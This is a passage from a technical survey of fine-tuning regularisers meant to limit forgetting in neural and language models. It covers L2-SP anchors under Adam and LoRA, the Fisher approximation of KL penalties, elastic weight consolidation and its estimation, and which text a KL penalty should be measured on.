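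Tian and colleagues' experiments suggest that the total distance the weights move is a poor guide to a model's behaviour. They fine-tuned CLIP, an image model, to classify clip art, then tested it on the same categories in other styles, such as sketches and paintings. An L2 anchor with λ = 0.001 cut the distance moved from 0.59 to 0.34, but accuracy on the other styles stayed at about 41%. A selective anchor, which pulls a layer back towards its starting weights only when the task gradient is already pushing it that way, reached 45.3% at the same distance. The tests measured transfer to other styles rather than forgetting, but they show that two models equally far from the start can behave quite differently.

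Short training has an effect similar to an anchor. After T steps of plain gradient descent with learning rate η, a weight with curvature h has covered 1 − (1−ηh)^T of the distance to the optimum. When h is small, this fraction is about ηhT, roughly the same as with an anchor of strength λ = 1/(ηT). An explicit anchor much weaker than this adds little. The comparison does not hold under Adam, the optimiser family that most fine-tuning uses, because Adam takes larger steps relative to the gradient where gradients are small.

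### Two implementations under Adam

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so weights with large and small gradients take steps of similar size. A program can add the anchor before this division or after it:

```
# Version A: penalty in the loss
g     = task_gradient + lam * (theta - theta0)
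theta = theta - eta * adam(g)

# Version B: separate step
theta = theta - eta * adam(task_gradient) - eta * lam * (theta - theta0)
```

*Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) compares adding an ordinary weight-decay penalty to the loss with shrinking the weights in a separate step. Under plain gradient descent, the two methods are equivalent if the coefficient is rescaled by the learning rate. Under Adam, no single coefficient makes them match for every weight. AdamW, which uses the separate step, is now the standard optimiser for language-model pretraining, according to *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026).

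Take two weights that have each moved 0.001 from their starting values, with λ = 0.01. The penalty's gradient is 0.00001 for both:

| Typical task gradient | Pull per step, version A | Pull per step, version B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01η | 0.00001η |
| 0.0001 | 0.1η | 0.00001η |

In version A, Adam divides the pull by the typical gradient, so the weight with larger gradients returns more slowly. In version B, both weights return at the same rate, but with this λ the pull is negligible compared with Adam's own steps, which can be as large as η. At a learning rate of 0.00001, version B would remove only 0.01% of the distance over 1,000 steps. To match version A's pull, version B would need a λ of 10 for the first weight and 100 for the second.

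The two versions also settle at different points. Version A divides the task gradient and the penalty gradient by the same number, so they balance at h/(h+λ). Version B divides only the task gradient. If that divisor stays fixed at s, the balance point becomes h/(h+λs). Loshchilov and Hutter prove the corresponding result for ordinary decay, but warn that real Adam changes s at every step. Version B therefore penalises movement more heavily in weights with large task gradients than the plain squared penalty would. Because those gradients come from the new task, the extra weighting doesn't specifically protect old abilities.

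In *Recall and Learn*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2020) built version B into an optimiser called RecAdam, with a coefficient of 5,000. Their printed update multiplies the weights' distance from their pretrained values by 5,000 but leaves out the learning rate, which would make the weights far overshoot those values. They presumably meant to include their learning rate of 0.00002, in which case the pull removes 10% of the distance per step. They started training from random weights, relied on the pull to bring back the pretrained ones, and gradually phased it out during training.

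On BERT-base, an early language model, RecAdam beat ordinary fine-tuning on seven of eight language-understanding tasks, with an average gain of 1.1% across all eight. It did best on the tasks with little data. These scores measure performance on the fine-tuning tasks, and the paper does not treat retention as a goal.

### Why λ does not carry over

The squared distance grows with the number of weights. If every weight moves by 0.0001, the squared distance is 80 in a model with 8 billion weights and 1.25 in one with 125 million. With λ = 0.01 and a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance, the larger model's penalty is 0.4, about the size of a typical SFT loss. If a program averages over the weights instead of summing them, that penalty falls to 5 × 10⁻¹¹, and λ would have to be 80 million to produce the same anchor.

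When the program uses a sum, the pull on each weight doesn't depend on how many weights there are. The curvature of the task loss does change with model size, though, and so does the effect of a given λ. Suppose N weights all feed one output, which rises by the sum of their changes, and the task requires a rise of 1. The task loss is ½(1 − sum of changes)², and its curvature along the direction in which all the weights move together is N. With the penalty, the output rises by N/(N+λ) of the required amount. For λ = 10, that is 50% with 10 weights and 99% with 1,000. Real networks scale their weights and inputs with size in more complicated ways, so λ needs tuning again for each model.

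Rounding can also weaken the anchor. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding can erase a weight change of 0.0001. The program should use a 32-bit copy of the current weights when computing their difference from the reference weights.

### Which weights to include, and where to keep the old ones

Some fine-tuning adds weights that the base model didn't have, such as embeddings for new tokens or a layer that outputs class labels. Their starting values are usually random, so there is no reason to hold them there. Li, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Hyperparameters for Fine-tuning*, give the original L2-SP formula, which splits the weights into inherited ones θ′ and new ones θ″:

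$$\frac{\lambda_1}{2}\|\theta'-\theta_0\|^2+\frac{\lambda_2}{2}\|\theta''\|^2$$

The penalty pulls inherited weights towards their values before fine-tuning and new weights towards zero. Ordinary SFT on a chat model often adds no weights, and then only the term for inherited weights remains.

The stored copy takes as much memory as a reference model kept at the same precision. Because the subtraction works weight by weight, the copy can be split across GPUs in the same way as the model, and each GPU needs only its own part. The copy never runs as a model, so it avoids the hangs that Chen, Zhuang and colleagues encountered when they added a reference model to ZeRO-3.

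### L2 anchors and LoRA

In LoRA, the model equals the base model when the trained product BA is zero, so a true L2 anchor penalises ‖BA‖², the sum of the squared entries of BA. This requires no separate stored copy of the base weights. The penalty can also be computed without forming BA, because ‖BA‖² equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of (BᵀB)(AAᵀ), and at rank 32 both BᵀB and AAᵀ are only 32 by 32.

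Most LoRA training instead applies weight decay to A and B separately. Tian and colleagues treat this as the LoRA form of L2-SP, since both pull the change towards zero. But the smallest possible penalty on the factors grows linearly with the strength of the change, while a squared penalty on their product grows quadratically. For a rank-one change of strength σ, built from factors of lengths a and b with ab = σ, the factor penalty ½(a² + b²) is smallest when both lengths equal √σ, where it equals σ. A squared penalty on the product would be ½σ².

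A general matrix has several such directions, whose strengths are its singular values. The smallest possible factor penalty is the sum of these singular values, called the nuclear norm. *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima* (2024) and *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum or It Fails* (2025) state this equivalence for LoRA, within its rank limit. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) credits the general result to Srebro and colleagues in 2004.

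The nuclear norm pulls on every non-zero singular value with the same force λ, however small it is. With task curvature h, it therefore subtracts λ/h from each strength and removes any direction weaker than that. The squared penalty multiplies each strength by h/(h+λ). With h = 1 and λ = 0.5:

| Strength at the task's optimum | With decay on the factors | With a squared penalty on the product |
|---|---|---|
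| 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.27 |

Decay on the factors removes weak changes completely and leaves strong ones closer to full size than a squared penalty on the product does. If a few large changes cause most of the forgetting, decay on the factors should therefore protect against it less.

The equivalence between the factor penalty and the nuclear norm holds at the minimum, which a short run may not reach. LoRA usually starts with B at zero and A at random values, so the factor penalty is positive before the model has changed. *GPart* (2026) describes weight decay on the factors as controlling only an upper bound on the size of the change. In image networks with factorised layers, *Initialization and Regularization of Factorized Neural Layers* (2021) found that the factor penalty stayed very close to the nuclear norm throughout training, but that penalising the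 product directly gave better models.

The rate of decay also differs. If each step multiplies both factors by 1 − ηλ, their product is multiplied by (1 − ηλ)² and shrinks about twice as fast as intended. *LoRA-Muon* (2026) corrects this by multiplying each factor by the square root of 1 − ηλ. Both rates are small at common settings. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a coefficient of 0.01, 1,000 steps of decay without this correction shrink each factor by 0.1%.

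### From Gaussian priors to L2-SP

The L2 anchor also has a statistical interpretation that predates today's language models. Suppose that, before seeing the new data, a statistician believes each weight lies near its old value, with a normal (Gaussian) distribution of variance σ² around it. The most probable weights after seeing n examples minimise

$$n\,L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$$

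where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the average loss per example. Dividing by n gives an L2 anchor with λ = 1/(nσ²), so ten times as much data calls for a λ one tenth as large.

In 2004, Chelba and Acero (*Adaptation of Maximum Entropy Capitalizer*) used this kind of adaptation on a program that restores capital letters to text. They trained it on 20 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* from 1987 and adapted it to broadcast news from 1996. Their related patent, *Adaptation of Exponential Models*, uses the old model's parameters to define the prior for the new one. For neural language models, *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (He, Chen and Zhu, 2023) traces the use of the penalty to limit forgetting to Wiese and colleagues in 2017.

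Li, Grandvalet and Davoine introduced the name L2-SP in 2018, for image classifiers. They wanted better accuracy on the new task, and compared their penalty with ordinary weight decay. On three datasets that closely resembled the pretraining images, it reduced the error by between 1.1 and 4.6 percentage points. Li, Chaudhari and colleagues then repeated the comparison with the same hyperparameter search for both methods, and added four datasets, most of them less similar to the pretraining images:

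| Dataset | Error with ordinary decay (%) | Error with L2-SP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 16.79 | 13.86 |
| Caltech | 14.98 | 14.45 |
| Indoor scenes | 23.00 | 21.77 |
| Birds | 22.51 | 22.32 |
| Cars | 10.10 | 9.59 |
| Flowers | 5.70 | 5.28 |
| Aircraft | 13.03 | 13.31 |

They concluded that anchoring may not help on dissimilar tasks. The table supports this only in part. Dogs improved by far the most and Aircraft got worse, which fits, but error fell by a larger proportion on Cars and Flowers than on Caltech. On Dogs, the distance from the starting weights grew considerably before it levelled off, so they doubted that staying close to the start explained the benefit even there.

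Plested, Shen and Gedeon (2021) also found mixed results in *Rethinking binary hyperparameters for deep transfer learning for image classification*. L2-SP raised accuracy on Caltech from 83.7% to 84.5%, but lowered it on Aircraft from 93.8% to 93.3% and on Cars by 0.2 points. Anchoring only the lower layers and letting the upper ones decay towards zero recovered those losses. The paper's text reports that L2-SP also did worse on a dataset of textures, but its results table shows L2-SP a point better. These image experiments show that an anchor can reduce task fit when the new task is far from the old one, but none of them measured retention, so they don't show what the anchor preserves in exchange.

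### Theory from 2026

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, study when a fine-tuned model behaves as if its outputs were a linear function of the change in its weights. For a linear model with squared error, the task loss is exactly quadratic, so the formula h/(h+λ) holds exactly. Keeping the weights close to their start makes the linear approximation more plausible. For an anchor of constant strength they prove that after training time t

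$$\|\theta_t-\theta_0\| \le C\,\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}$$

where C depends on the starting error and on how sensitive the outputs are to the weights. Without an anchor the bound grows in proportion to t, while with one it never exceeds C/λ. Their bound on the gap between the model and its linear version is less reassuring, because it keeps growing with training time even when λ is large.

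The proofs assume squared error and plain gradient descent. The experiments fine-tuned RoBERTa-base (125 million weights) with cross-entropy, AdamW, LoRA and a selective anchor like Tian and colleagues'. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if sentences are grammatical, raising λ from 0 to 10 cut the distance moved from 0.96 to 0.35 and lowered accuracy only from 79.7% to 79.6%. At λ = 50 accuracy fell to 74.6%. On SST-2, a sentiment test, a weak anchor moved the model further from its linear version, and only λ of 5 or more kept it closer than no anchor did. Setting λ = 1 reduced the distance on CoLA by 36%, whereas λ = 0.001 reduced the distance by 42% in Tian and colleagues' CLIP runs. The experiments did not test what RoBERTa forgot.

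In *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) did measure retention, but in a much simpler model. Each hidden unit computes max(0, w·x), where w is the unit's weight vector and x is the input, and the network sums the units' outputs, each multiplied by an output weight a. The network began with 20 correct features and one spare unit close to zero, and had to learn a twenty-first feature from 4,000 examples. They measured damage by refitting the output weights and testing the network on the old task.

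Their theorems cover a different method, which trains the output layer much faster than the hidden layer, and L2-SP appears only in the experiments. In those, L2-SP learned the new feature with little damage to the old ones, while full fine-tuning damaged them and generalised worse. L2-SP had some advantage in tuning, because they tried about a dozen values of λ for it and only three or four learning rates for each method. It also needed many more passes over the data than full fine-tuning to reach its best result.

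The good result depended on anchoring only the hidden layer. Anchoring every weight made performance substantially worse. A unit with a weight vector of length 0.01 and an output weight of 100 computes the same function as one with length 1 and output weight 1. If only the hidden layer is anchored, a spare unit that starts near zero can learn a feature by moving a squared distance of about 0.0001. If both layers are anchored, the smallest total squared distance that learns the feature is about 2, for the same reason that weight decay on LoRA's two factors produces a nuclear norm penalty.

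When Boursier and Flammarion replaced the ideal starting weights with weights from actual pretraining, L2-SP still recovered the new feature with little damage, although the fast-output-layer method seemed to do slightly better. Full fine-tuning made predictions worse even when the old features had barely turned, with a cosine similarity of about 99.7% between an old feature and its tuned version. The setting favours an anchor because the old features are already exactly right for the new task. They expect L2-SP to hinder fine-tuning when a task needs small but real changes to those features.

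## How are the two penalties related mathematically?

For small weight changes, a KL penalty is approximately a squared distance between the old and new weights, weighted by a matrix called the Fisher information. Unlike the L2 anchor, it penalizes a weight change more if the change has a larger effect on the model's predictions. Replacing the Fisher matrix with the identity gives the L2 anchor. Keeping only its diagonal gives elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which a few research groups have tried on language models.

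### From KL to a squared distance

At one position in a text, let $p_v(\theta)$ be the probability that a model with weights θ gives to token v. The reference model has weights θ₀ and the tuned model has weights θ₀ + Δθ, so the forward KL is

$$\sum_v p_v(\theta_0)\left[\ln p_v(\theta_0)-\ln p_v(\theta_0+\Delta\theta)\right]$$

A Taylor series approximates the second logarithm near θ₀:

$$\ln p_v(\theta_0+\Delta\theta)\approx\ln p_v(\theta_0)+g_v^\top\Delta\theta+\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top H_v\,\Delta\theta$$

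Here $g_v$ is the vector of first derivatives of $\ln p_v$ with respect to the weights, and $H_v$ is the matrix of second derivatives, both taken at θ₀. Substituting the series into the KL cancels the $\ln p_v(\theta_0)$ terms and leaves

$$-\Big(\sum_v p_v g_v\Big)^\top\Delta\theta-\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top\Big(\sum_v p_v H_v\Big)\Delta\theta$$

The first sum is zero. Each $p_v g_v$ equals $\nabla p_v$, and the probabilities always add up to 1, so their derivatives add up to 0. For the second sum, differentiating $g_v=\nabla p_v/p_v$ gives $H_v=\nabla^2p_v/p_v-g_vg_v^\top$. The $\nabla^2p_v$ parts add up to zero for the same reason as before, and the two remaining minus signs cancel:

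$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta,\qquad F=\sum_v p_v\,g_vg_v^\top$$

F is the Fisher information matrix. Its i-th diagonal entry is the average squared sensitivity of the log-probabilities to weight i, and its other entries describe how pairs of weights act together. The omitted terms are cubic or higher in Δθ. *Natural Gradient Methods* (2023) also derives F as the second derivative of the KL at the point where the two models coincide.

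The reverse KL has the same quadratic term. Swapping the two models gives the same formula with F computed at the tuned weights. That F differs from the original by an amount roughly proportional to Δθ, which adds only cubic terms, so the two directions give nearly the same gradient when drift is small. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, expands the reverse KL and notes that the other direction gives the same result.

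Some papers omit the factor ½ from the KL approximation. Riemer and colleagues write the KL as approximately ΔθᵀFΔθ, although they include the ½ in their next formula, which treats the penalty as a Gaussian prior on the weights. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) and Martens both include the ½ in the approximation. The omission matters when converting a KL coefficient into an EWC coefficient, because the usual EWC formula has its own ½. The two coefficients should be equal, but leaving the ½ out of the KL approximation makes the EWC coefficient twice as large.

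The derivation covers a single position. A KL penalty averages over many positions, so its F is the average of the F's at those positions and depends on the text they come from. A weight that affects only the model's predictions on program code has a large Fisher value on code and a value near zero on recipes. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the choice of text explicit by defining the Fisher matrix relative to a reference distribution that represents the abilities to retain. It then uses the matrix to select training documents by whether their gradients point in high-Fisher or low-Fisher directions.

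### Full, diagonal and identity

For a model with 8 billion weights, F has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, which is too many to store. A KL penalty doesn't require storing F because it compares the two models' predictions directly, and this comparison includes the effects of the whole matrix and of the cubic terms.

EWC, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, keeps only the diagonal, one number per weight:

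$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{SFT}}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_{ii}\,(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2$$

Setting every $F_{ii}$ to 1 turns the EWC penalty into the L2 anchor. In the Bayesian reading, the L2 anchor corresponds to equal uncertainty about every weight, whereas EWC corresponds to less uncertainty about weights with a high Fisher value.

EWC needs old text only once, to compute the Fisher values before training starts. After that, it adds about as little computation per step as an L2 anchor, and it stores two extra numbers per weight, the starting value and the Fisher value. A KL penalty on old text needs that text at every step.

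### Two directions, three penalties

Suppose the weights can move in two directions, and the new task is best served by moving a distance of 1 in each. The task loss has curvature 10 along the first direction and 1 along the second. The loss on old abilities has curvature 0.1 and 10. If the model moves m₁ and m₂, then

$$\text{task loss left}=\tfrac12\left[10(1-m_1)^2+(1-m_2)^2\right],\qquad \text{old-ability loss}=\tfrac12\left[0.1\,m_1^2+10\,m_2^2\right]$$

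Let the penalty be $\frac{\lambda}{2}(f_1m_1^2+f_2m_2^2)$. By the same algebra as for the L2 anchor, the model moves a fraction h/(h+λf) of the way to the task optimum along a direction with task curvature h. The L2 anchor has f = 1 in both directions. A KL penalty on old text has f equal to the old-ability curvature, if the old-ability loss is the drift on old text. A KL penalty on task text has f equal to the task curvature, if the Fisher on task text equals the task curvature.

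A fair comparison requires a separate λ for each penalty, chosen so that all three leave the same task loss:

| Penalty | λ | Move m₁ | Move m₂ | Task loss left | Old-ability loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5.05 |
| KL on old text | 1 | 0.990 | 0.091 | 0.414 | 0.09 |
| L2 anchor | 2.28 | 0.814 | 0.305 | 0.414 | 0.50 |
| KL on task text | 0.378 | 0.726 | 0.726 | 0.414 | 2.66 |

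The KL penalty on old text allows nearly all of the movement in the first direction, which is useful and almost harmless, and blocks movement in the second, which is harmful. The L2 anchor partly achieves the same result, but only because the harmful direction happens to have low task curvature.

With f = h, the fraction h/(h+λf) becomes 1/(1+λ) in every direction, whatever its curvature. The KL penalty on task text therefore shrinks the whole update by the same factor, and the result lies on the straight line between the base model and the unpenalised one. To this order of approximation, scaling down the finished unpenalised update would give the same model. The forward KL's blended target also gives the demonstrated token a weight of 1/(1+λ).

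These numbers were chosen to make the cases differ. If the old-ability curvatures were 10 and 1, like the task's, the two KL penalties would be identical and leave an old-ability loss of 2.90, while the L2 anchor would leave a higher loss of 3.36. The KL penalty on old text can't do worse than the others in this example, because it penalizes exactly what the last column measures. In practice, replay text only partly represents the abilities tested later.

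The assumption that the task Fisher equals the task curvature is also an idealisation. Martens splits the curvature of a loss into two parts. The first comes from the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's outputs. For the SFT loss, this part equals the Fisher because the second derivatives with respect to the logits don't depend on which token is correct. The second part multiplies the prediction errors by the curvature of the logits as functions of the weights. It vanishes if the logits are linear in the weights or if the model already predicts the data well, but the model predicts poorly on a new task when it assigns low probability to the correct answers.

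### Where the approximation breaks

Large updates are the obvious problem. Suppose one weight simply adds to the logit of "water", which has a probability of 0.1 under the reference model. The Fisher value of that weight is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, and the exact KLs are easy to compute:

| Rise in the logit | ½ΔθᵀFΔθ | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00045 | 0.00046 | 0.00047 |
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.059 | 0.073 |
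| 3 | 0.405 | 0.768 | 1.004 |

When the logit for "water" rises by 3, its probability reaches 0.69, and the quadratic formula gives about half the forward KL and two fifths of the reverse KL. The error is worse for a prediction that starts out nearly certain. If a token has a probability of 0.99, its Fisher value is only 0.0099, because small changes to its logit hardly affect its probability. Lowering the logit by 5 reduces the probability to 0.40 and produces a forward KL of 0.86, but the quadratic formula gives only 0.12. A penalty built on the Fisher can therefore give a model's most confident predictions little protection against large changes.

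Some weight changes leave the outputs exactly as they were, and there the quadratic formula can err in the other direction. Take a model whose output is the product of two weights, a and b, both starting at 1, and let the true cost be half the squared change in the product. Near the start, raising either weight has the same effect, so all four entries of F are 1. The diagonal entries are both 1 too, which makes EWC identical to the L2 anchor here:

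| New a, b | True cost | Full F | Diagonal F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1, 1.1 | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 1.1, 0.9 | 0.00005 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 2, 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.625 |

In the first two rows, EWC gives both moves the same penalty because it discards the off-diagonal entries, although one move changes the output noticeably and the other hardly changes it. In the third row, the output doesn't change at all, so a true KL penalty is zero. The penalty with the full F is still positive because it approximates a curved path of equivalent weights as a straight line.

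F also changes as the weights move, so a stored copy becomes outdated. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, trained an image model on a sequence of tasks and compared the original Fisher values for early tasks with values computed later for the same tasks. The cosine similarity, which depends mostly on the largest values, fell gradually, while the ranking of the weights by Fisher value changed much less. The overall size of the Fisher on an early task's data fluctuated around its original value, so the same λ protected that task more strongly at some times than at others.

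### Estimating the Fisher

The definition of $F_{ii}$ contains two averages, one over the old inputs and one over the outputs the model itself would give. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, points out that the original EWC paper doesn't explain how to compute them and that published implementations differ. The exact method computes a gradient for every possible output and weights each squared gradient by the model's probability for that output. For a language model, this would require more than 100,000 gradients at every position of the text. Sampling one output from the model's own distribution takes much less computation and is still correct on average.

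The "empirical Fisher" uses the correct label from the data instead. In the earlier example, a weight adds to the logit of "tea". If "tea" is the correct next token and the model gives it a probability of 0.9, the true Fisher value is 0.09 and the empirical value is (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01. If the model gives it 0.1, the true value is still 0.09, but the empirical value is 0.81. The two agree on average if the data follow the model's probabilities. Otherwise the empirical Fisher gives a weight too much importance where the model is wrong and too little where it is right. Kunstner, Hennig and Balles (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, advised against the empirical Fisher for a different use, speeding up optimisation.

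A cruder version is probably the most common. PyTorch normally returns only the combined gradient of a whole batch, so several popular programs square that gradient. Gradients in opposite directions cancel before the squaring. If the gradients of 128 examples were independent and had an expected value of zero, squaring their mean would give a value 128 times too small on average.

Van de Ven tested five methods on small image classifiers, with 30 runs each. The classifiers learned five two-class tasks in turn. On handwritten digits every method reached about 99% with its own best λ, against 85.4% with no penalty, but the batched method needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one. On photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset the best scores differed too:

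| Method | Final accuracy (%) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 84.91 | 0.65 |
| Exact, 500 examples | 84.57 | 0.72 |
| One sampled label | 83.77 | 0.72 |
| Empirical | 83.28 | 0.77 |
| Batched empirical | 83.38 | 0.66 |
| No penalty | 69.53 | 1.34 |

He recommends computing the Fisher exactly on fewer examples if time is short. This table supports that advice only weakly, because the gap between the exact and empirical methods is 1.6 points, about 1.6 times its standard error if the runs are independent. It much more strongly supports his warning against copying λ from a paper whose code may compute the Fisher differently.

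The size of the Fisher values causes problems even within a single program. In *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 100 small question-answering tasks in sequence and tried EWC as one of the penalties. The Fisher values differed so much between tasks that the team rescaled each new set to the average of the first. Rescaling to an average of 1 instead would have changed the effective λ by several orders of magnitude.

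Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, argue that the Fisher underestimates the importance of some weights. After training, a model is usually confident and correct on its old data, so the gradients nearly vanish and EWC treats important weights as unimportant. They fix this by reversing the sign of every logit when computing the importance values. In the example where "tea" has a probability of 0.9, "coffee" 0.09 and "water" 0.01, the reversed probability of "tea" is about 0.01 and its importance rises from 0.01 to 0.98. They report clear gains over ordinary EWC on image classification and on instruction tuning with images. However, the resulting matrix no longer approximates the KL for small changes. It may work better because fine-tuning makes large changes, for which a near-zero Fisher value is misleading.

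An approximate Fisher can still work better than an L2 anchor. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) reuses Adam's running average of squared batch gradients as the importance values in EWC. Both these values and a properly computed Fisher worked significantly better than the identity matrix, which turns EWC into an L2 anchor.

### EWC on Gemma 2

In *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025) taught more Lithuanian to the instruction-tuned, 2-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 2. They trained all its weights to predict the next token on a tenth of the Lithuanian part of CulturaX, a large web-text collection. This is continued pretraining rather than SFT, but the penalty works the same way. Gemma's original training data were unavailable, so they computed an empirical Fisher on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. They trained one model for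 each of six values of λ, from 0 to 10¹².

These λ values are large because Fisher values are tiny. If one example's gradient has length 1 across 2 billion weights, its average squared entry is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. A λ of 10⁹ then penalizes changes to the average weight about as strongly as an L2 anchor with λ = 0.5.

Without EWC, accuracy dropped sharply on the seven benchmarks, which covered reading, common sense, science and mathematics in both languages. With EWC, the model kept its English performance on all seven, and its Lithuanian performance improved on five. It kept its ability in school mathematics, which is largely absent from CulturaX, only when λ was above about 10⁶. At λ = 10¹², the model performed much as it had before training. In a separate test, another model judged the fluency of the Lithuanian answers, and the results were good when λ was below 10⁹ and worse when it was above.

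So a range of λ values limited forgetting while still letting the model learn, and the range seems to have been wide. The experiment didn't compare EWC with an L2 anchor or a KL penalty, so we can't tell whether the Fisher weighting was responsible. The Fisher values came from MMLU, which was also one of the seven benchmarks. The learning rate of 0.0002 is high for training every weight, which may have made the run without a penalty look worse than it would have with careful tuning. Šliogeris and colleagues say that estimating the Fisher on MMLU still needs a theoretical justification.

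### EWC with LoRA

The example with a and b applies to LoRA's two factors. Zheng and colleagues prove that separate EWC penalties on the factors generally differ from a penalty on the change in the full weight matrix, because the separate penalties omit the term that couples the factors.

Their method, EWC-LoRA, instead computes one Fisher value for each entry of the full matrix and penalises the squared entries of the product, weighted by those values. After each task it merges the product into the model, multiplies the stored Fisher values by 0.9 and adds the new task's values. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes that an image model learned in ten stages, the final accuracies were:

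| Penalty | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (plain LoRA) | 82.99 |
| Identity matrix | 83.02 |
| Fixed Fisher, computed in advance | 83.87 |
| Separate Fishers for the two factors | 86.41 |
| EWC-LoRA | 87.91 |

Using the identity matrix, which makes the penalty an L2 anchor on the product, gave almost no improvement. Replacing it with a fixed Fisher matrix added less than a point, and updating the Fisher after every task added another four. Most of the benefit therefore came from remeasuring importance on each task the model had just learned, which someone fine-tuning a base model once can't do.

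Zheng and colleagues tested their method on language with two fairly small models, T5-large and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using four text-classification datasets in three orders. Its average accuracy after the last task was 76.4% on T5, against 75.0% for O-LoRA, which keeps each task's LoRA matrices separate and discourages overlap between them. On Llama it was 63.1%, against 60.0% for O-LoRA and 60.3% for TreeLoRA. The advantage nearly disappeared in the third order, where the method was 0.1 points behind on T5 and 0.3 points ahead of O-LoRA on Llama. The comparison leaves out plain LoRA, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty on language models.

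These scores also measure how well the model remembers earlier tasks in the sequence, not how well it keeps the abilities it had before fine-tuning. Unless the experimenter supplies a starting Fisher, the stored values begin at zero and the first task has no penalty. To protect the base model's abilities, the experimenter would need to compute a Fisher on old text, as in the Gemma experiment.

Merging creates a further problem when the factors are penalised separately. Zhang and colleagues' program started each task with fresh LoRA factors but kept the old importance values, applying each one to the entry in the same row and column even though that entry now did something different. They measured the effect with synaptic intelligence, a method related to EWC that rates a weight by how much its past movement reduced the loss. On random pairs of symbols, that penalty and merging worked less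 well together than their separate effects would suggest, with an interaction of −3.0 percentage points in final accuracy. On two datasets of ordinary questions, the interaction was close to zero.

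## On which text should the KL penalty be measured?

A KL penalty directly constrains predictions only on the text where it is computed, so the choice of text largely determines which abilities it protects. Using the task text requires the least extra computation because it is already in the batch. The most obvious source of replay text is the base model's pretraining data, but developers rarely publish it, so experimenters instead use a public corpus, text that the base model generates from an empty prompt, or its answers to general requests.

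### The fine-tuning examples

*Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) points out that a KL penalty on translation examples places no constraint on other prompts. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) measured how much this matters by teaching new facts to three small instruction-tuned models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini. Each model learned 9,600 question–answer pairs from engineering documents and, in a separate run, 9,600 from recent biomedical articles. They then tested the models on IFEval, which uses instructions that a program can check, such as "answer in lowercase". Scores fell by 44.9 points on average after plain SFT, and by 43.3 with a forward KL penalty on the training answers (λ = 0.25).

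Answer length probably explains much of this. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the base models' answers to general instructions averaged about 340. A penalty measured on 30-token answers never compares the two models' predictions halfway through a long letter or a proof. Plain SFT shortened the median IFEval response from 190 words to 20, and adding the penalty hardly changed that.

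The penalty on task text did help on a set of mathematics problems, where it reduced the drop in score from 28.0 points to 12.7. Riemer and colleagues had more success with task text in their LoRA runs, while Chavan and colleagues got no reliable retention from it.

### Pretraining text and substitutes for it

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues pretrained small models themselves, so they had the real pretraining data. They trained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of educational web pages, then tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical web text. They added a forward KL penalty with λ = 10, computed either on the original web pages or on text the model had generated. Both versions caused less forgetting than any other method in the comparison, and they did about equally well. Ordinary next-token training on replay text did almost as well.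 With LoRA, the model learned less mathematics than with full fine-tuning and forgot more.

A λ of 10 would be extreme on task text, because the blended target would give the demonstrated token a weight of only 1/11. Separate text has no demonstrated token for the penalty to conflict with. A model with enough spare capacity can fit the new task and keep its old predictions on the separate text, so a strong penalty there doesn't necessarily make the model fit the task much worse.

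Each self-generated sample in this experiment began with a label for the corpus that the model should imitate, an advantage that users of released models lack. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a released chat model whose pretraining data are private, Marek and colleagues supplied only the start token, which marks the beginning of a document in pretraining. The model still produced text that looked like pretraining documents, including the title of a clinical trial, an essay on Cinderella and the beginning of a Python program.

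They then tuned Llama on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing circuits, and measured retention on three tests of science and general knowledge. A KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting both on the self-generated text and on a substitute, the public pretraining corpus of another model, OLMo 3. But ordinary next-token training on the substitute corpus caused more forgetting than fine-tuning with no replay.

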